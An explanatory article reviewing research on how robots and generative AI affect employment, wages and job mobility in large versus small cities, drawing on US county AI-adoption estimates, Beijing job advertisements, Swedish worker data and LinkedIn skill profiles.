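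The evidence on robots fits the forecasts better. In *Robots and Jobs*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 by the share of workers in industries that were installing robots. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Exposure to robots depends on a place's industries, so robots can affect a large car-making city as much as a small one.

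The long-run effect of robots may differ from place to place. Czaller, Eriksson and Lengyel, in *Reducing automation risk through career mobility*, cite a 2020 study which found that investment in labour-replacing technology in American metropolitan regions led to employment growth. They also cite German evidence that employers introducing robots gave workers new tasks to avoid layoffs.

Figures for Sweden show how a large city can lose exposed jobs and still do well. Between 2005 and 2013, employment grew by 11.8% in the areas around Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö and fell by about 1% in small regions, but manufacturing jobs declined at a similar pace in every type of region. The larger regions gained many jobs that require a degree, while the smallest did not.

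Total employment held up better in large cities, mainly because they created new jobs. But they still lost jobs that technology could do, and they seem to have lost more routine office jobs than small cities did. A clerk whose job disappears benefits from the growth only if she can get one of the new jobs.

### Where people use generative AI

Christoph Hedtrich, who co-wrote the argument about IT prices, has pointed out that if it is right, expensive cities should also see the strongest effects of AI. Testing this would require data on how much firms in each city use AI and what happens to their staff. So far, researchers have better data on AI use than on what happens to staff.

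Microsoft researchers Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated AI use in every American county in *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*. They put the share of working-age people who use AI at 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.8% in other counties that contain a town of at least 5,000 people, and 16.2% in the most rural counties. The metropolitan figure combines large and small metropolitan areas.

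The 35 largest cities differ almost as much as metropolitan and rural counties do. AI use ranges from almost 40% in Washington to just over 25% in Pittsburgh, according to Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026). Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta are also near the top, and many older industrial cities are near the bottom. Misra and colleagues conclude that population alone does not explain the differences. Use is higher in counties with more jobs in professional services, information, finance and health care, and lower in counties with more jobs in manufacturing, farming, construction and mining, even after controlling for age, income and type of county.

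AI use is also much higher in places with many students. Of the 15 counties with the highest use among those with at least 10,000 working-age residents, 13 are in the top 5% for their share of 18- to 24-year-olds. Use averages 28.6% in counties with many people in this age group and 20.3% in the others, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026). AI use is therefore higher in some small university cities than in most large cities.

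Estimates for small places are less reliable than those for large ones. Misra and colleagues used records of AI use on computers running Microsoft software. These are too sparse in many counties, so a statistical model supplements them with information from neighbouring counties, the state, residents' ages and whether the county is urban or rural. Where data are scarce, part of the estimated difference between urban and rural places therefore comes from the model itself. When the researchers left out one state at a time and predicted its larger counties from the rest of the country, the predictions correlated at 0.88 with the full estimates. This shows that the model is consistent, but there are no independent county figures to check it against.

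The Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the use of Anthropic's AI model Claude, covers American states instead of cities. In September 2025, it compared each state's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. The District of Columbia had the highest ratio, 3.82, so people there used Claude almost four times as much as expected for its working-age population. This probably overstates use in Washington as a whole, because the District includes the centre of the city but not its suburbs.

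California came third and New York fourth. States with 1% higher output per person had 1.8% higher use on average, but they varied widely around that trend. The company's best guess was that differences in local industries explain much of the remaining variation. Coding requests were especially common in California and financial ones in New York, and people in Hawaii asked for help with tourism at twice the national rate.

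The gaps between states are narrowing, but more slowly than before. In a later report, Anthropic (2026) found that the five states with the highest use accounted for 24% of use per person in February 2026, down from 30% in August 2025. At the current rate, use would be roughly equal across states in five to nine years, compared with an earlier estimate of two to five.

Early adopters may keep an advantage. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations with Claude about four percentage points more often than newer users, after controls for task, model, country and type of use. They may have learned from experience, or the people who kept using Claude may be those it suited best. Claude itself judged whether the conversations succeeded, which makes the measure less certain.

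None of these figures is a good measure of AI use at work, because 42% of Claude conversations in the February 2026 sample were personal and 12% were coursework. A city can rank high because of its students even if its employers have changed little.

### Pay in the exposed districts of Beijing

The most direct evidence on pay by place compares neighbourhoods within one large city. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses about 5 million online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024, each matched to one of 1,605 standard occupations. The researchers had five language models rate how much of each occupation's work generative AI could do, then averaged the results by neighbourhood. The most exposed neighbourhoods were in the central technology, finance and business districts.

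Advertised pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021 and then fell, while pay in the least exposed ones held fairly steady. Even so, the share of high-skill jobs in the exposed neighbourhoods kept rising. He and colleagues call this a "high-skill trap". They suggest that AI makes skilled tasks easier for others to do, and that too many educated workers are competing for the work that remains.

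During these years, the government also tightened its control of technology companies, the pandemic began and ended, and Beijing's property market declined. To separate the effect of AI, the researchers measured each neighbourhood's exposure in 2018 and compared how pay changed in more and less exposed neighbourhoods after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They also controlled for the other three shocks.

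By this method, advertised pay in a neighbourhood whose exposure was one standard deviation higher was about 14% lower after the release than it would otherwise have been. The gap was about 17.5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, but the 2024 figure was not statistically significant. When the researchers randomly shuffled the exposure scores among neighbourhoods 500 times, two shuffles gave a more extreme result.

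The method works only if pay in exposed and less exposed neighbourhoods would otherwise have followed the same path. The researchers found no significant difference between the two in 2020 and 2021. But pay in exposed neighbourhoods had begun to fall a year before ChatGPT, and the yearly estimates drift downwards from 2020 onwards. These early differences are small and uncertain and do not disprove the result, but a slump in technology and finance could explain part of it. A second method, which predicted exposure from each neighbourhood's industries, gave a larger fall in pay but failed the test for similar earlier trends.

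The evidence that skilled workers kept arriving is also indirect. It is a rise in the share of job advertisements that were for high-skill jobs, which shows what employers were looking for better than it shows who moved there. If employers were looking for more skilled workers, it is harder to explain why they offered them lower pay.

The study covers only neighbourhoods in Beijing, so it cannot show whether pay fell more in large cities than in small ones. It does suggest that a city's average could hide large differences between its centre and outskirts.

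### American employment and pay data

The best recent American data are broken down by occupation and age group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in their sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

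Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. The falls came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and they were in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace tasks.

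Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they control for the education that occupations require, exposed and unexposed occupations sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

Pay has also fallen in exposed occupations compared with others. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, compared occupations at the 90th and 10th percentiles of exposure in industries that rely on office and professional work. In official statistics up to 2025, median pay fell by 4.9% more in the more exposed occupations, with no detectable change in employment. In data from online profiles and job advertisements up to mid-2026, starting pay fell by about 10.8% more. The fall was largest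 in junior positions, where it affected workers of every age.

Neither study reports its main results by city size. Azar and colleagues have data for each metropolitan area, but their model of starting pay includes a separate term for every city in every year. This term absorbs anything that affects all of a city's workers at once, such as a local recession, leaving the difference between exposed and less exposed jobs. That makes the effect of AI easier to isolate, but the average effect cannot show whether exposed workers did worse in New York than in a small city. Separate estimates for large and small cities would show this.

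Researchers usually estimate local effects by combining national results or occupation scores with the local job mix, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains. Suppose half of the young workers in a large city and 35% of those in a small one would normally be in exposed occupations. If the 19% shortfall applied equally in both, the large city would have 9.5% fewer young people in work and the small one about 6.7% fewer. But this method assumes that the shortfall is the same everywhere, and a similar assumption was wrong for earlier technology in France.

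Other studies have found mixed effects of AI on employment. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* cites several studies in which demand or earnings fell for freelance writing and translation. It also cites a 2025 study by Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment rose on average in more exposed sectors and fell where AI replaces labour more directly. Large cities have many jobs of both kinds, so it is uncertain whether AI raises or lowers employment there.

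### Moving to a less exposed job

Azar and colleagues found that the rate of direct moves from one job to another in exposed occupations fell by 2.8 percentage points, or over a quarter, after ChatGPT's release. Workers in these occupations were no more likely to drop out of work for long. They seem to be staying in their jobs because they have fewer others to move to.

Czaller and colleagues tested whether large cities give workers more options for changing jobs. They followed a random tenth of the Swedish workforce from 2005 to 2013 and gave each worker's occupation Frey and Osborne's score for risk of automation. In a typical year, 6.1% of workers in the three metropolitan areas moved to an occupation with a lower score, compared with 5.1% in small regions.

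This might not be an effect of the city, for two reasons. Someone who moves from the countryside to Stockholm may get a safer job just because Stockholm has more of them, and ambitious people may choose to live in Stockholm. To address the first, the researchers left out the years in which people moved between types of region. To address the second, they compared each worker with themselves. If Anna worked for four years in a small region and four in Stockholm, the method compares how often she moved to safer jobs in each period. Her ambition and ability affect both periods, so they drop out of the comparison.

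With both corrections, workers in metropolitan areas had 19.5% higher odds of moving to a less automatable occupation. Workers in other large urban areas had no clear advantage. Metropolitan workers also had 20.6% higher odds of a move that lowered their automation score by at least ten percentage points, and 11.1% lower odds of one that raised it by as much. The yearly difference is small, since 19.5% higher odds would raise a rate of 5% to about 6%, but it can add up over a career.

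The comparison uses only people who worked in more than one type of region, about 12% of the sample. They were younger and more educated than the rest, so the results may not apply to everyone. The method also does not remove influences that change over time. People may move to a large city just when their careers were about to advance anyway, in which case the comparison would overstate the city's effect.

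Not everyone gained equally.

| Group | Increase in the odds of moving to a less automatable occupation in a metropolitan area |
|---|---|
| Men | 37.3% |
| Women | 24% |
| Workers with a degree | 41.5% |
| Workers without a degree | 18.3% |

The figures for men and women are both higher than the 19.5% for everyone, perhaps because the group estimates compare metropolitan areas only with small regions. Immigrants had limited chances of moving to safer work wherever they lived. Czaller and colleagues suggest this may be due to discrimination and to employers not recognising immigrants' qualifications.

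Workers mostly reached safer jobs by changing employer. The odds of such a move were 35% higher in metropolitan areas, while the odds of moving to a safer job within the same firm were 20% higher. This fits the idea that a large labour market helps because it has many employers. However, the difference disappeared for moves that cut the score by at least ten percentage points.

The groups that gain least from being in a large city are often the most likely to need a new job. A clerk without a degree has a better chance of finding one in Stockholm than in a small town, but the difference is much smaller than it is for graduates.

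The study's use of the Frey and Osborne scores also limits what we can learn from it about generative AI. Programming is safe and factory work is risky on those scores, but the reverse is true on the newer ones. A Swedish machine operator who retrained as a programmer in 2010 moved to a safer job on the old measure but a more exposed one on the new. Large cities may still help people change occupations, but the occupations that were safe in 2013 may no longer be.

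### Broad and narrow skills

Specialisation could make it harder for workers in large cities to adapt, since someone who has done only one narrow kind of work may have fewer jobs to move to. Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany (*Navigating the skill diversity frontier*, 2026) studied how the skills on 2.4 million American LinkedIn profiles before 2023 were related to people's careers between 2023 and 2025.

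They use "specialised" in yet another sense. A skill is specialised if it builds on more basic ones and few others build on it. For example, statistics can lead to machine learning, which can lead to work on generative AI models, so generative AI work is the most specialised of the three. They worked out this order from the profiles, where people who list an advanced skill usually also list the basic one, but not the other way round. A worker's specialisation is the average specialisation of the skills they list, and their diversity is the effective number of skill areas they cover, out of 12.

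Very specialised workers and very general ones both tend to cover few areas. Specialists have concentrated on one field, and generalists' skills tend to belong to the same broad family. Carpanelli and colleagues so also compared each worker's diversity with the highest diversity among similarly specialised workers. If a worker covers three areas and the highest figure in the group is six, the score is 0.5.

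Specialised workers tended to be in better-paid occupations but were hardly more likely to adapt in other ways. Workers with diverse skills were more likely to learn new skills, change roles and move to occupations less exposed to AI. Having diverse skills for one's level of specialisation was most strongly linked to learning new skills, changing roles and taking up AI skills.

These are correlations, and LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect record of skills. People choose what to list, and users are more likely to be in professional jobs. Someone who updates a profile often may seem to learn faster, although the researchers controlled for how often people had updated theirs in the past. The researchers did not compare cities.

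Even so, if the finer division of labour in large cities leaves workers with narrower skills, each worker may be less able to switch to a different kind of work. Czaller and colleagues found that metropolitan workers in Sweden switch to safer occupations more often, so the larger choice of jobs seems to have outweighed any such disadvantage there, at least before 2013. A researcher could test this directly by adding each worker's city to the LinkedIn analysis.

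### Which places would find it hardest to adapt

Researchers measure workers' ability to adapt by occupation, then use the local job mix to estimate it for places. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) built an index of how well workers in 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of the workforce, could cope with losing their jobs. Occupations highly exposed to AI tend to score well on the index, but 6.1 million workers are both highly exposed and poorly placed to find other work.

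Manning and colleagues were most concerned about college towns, state capitals and small cities because of the clerical work done there. Mark Muro, one of the researchers behind the analysis of places, says in Route Fifty that such work is "a lot of what a college is". Students in college towns use AI more than almost anyone else, while the office staff there may be among the people it harms most.

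The index gives every worker in an occupation the same value, so a secretary in New York and one in a small state capital count as equally able to adapt. If the Swedish results apply in the United States, the secretary in New York has more employers to choose from and a better chance of finding safer work. The index would then understate how much harder it is to adapt in small cities. But city size would matter less for secretaries than for graduates, since workers without degrees gained less from living in a large city.
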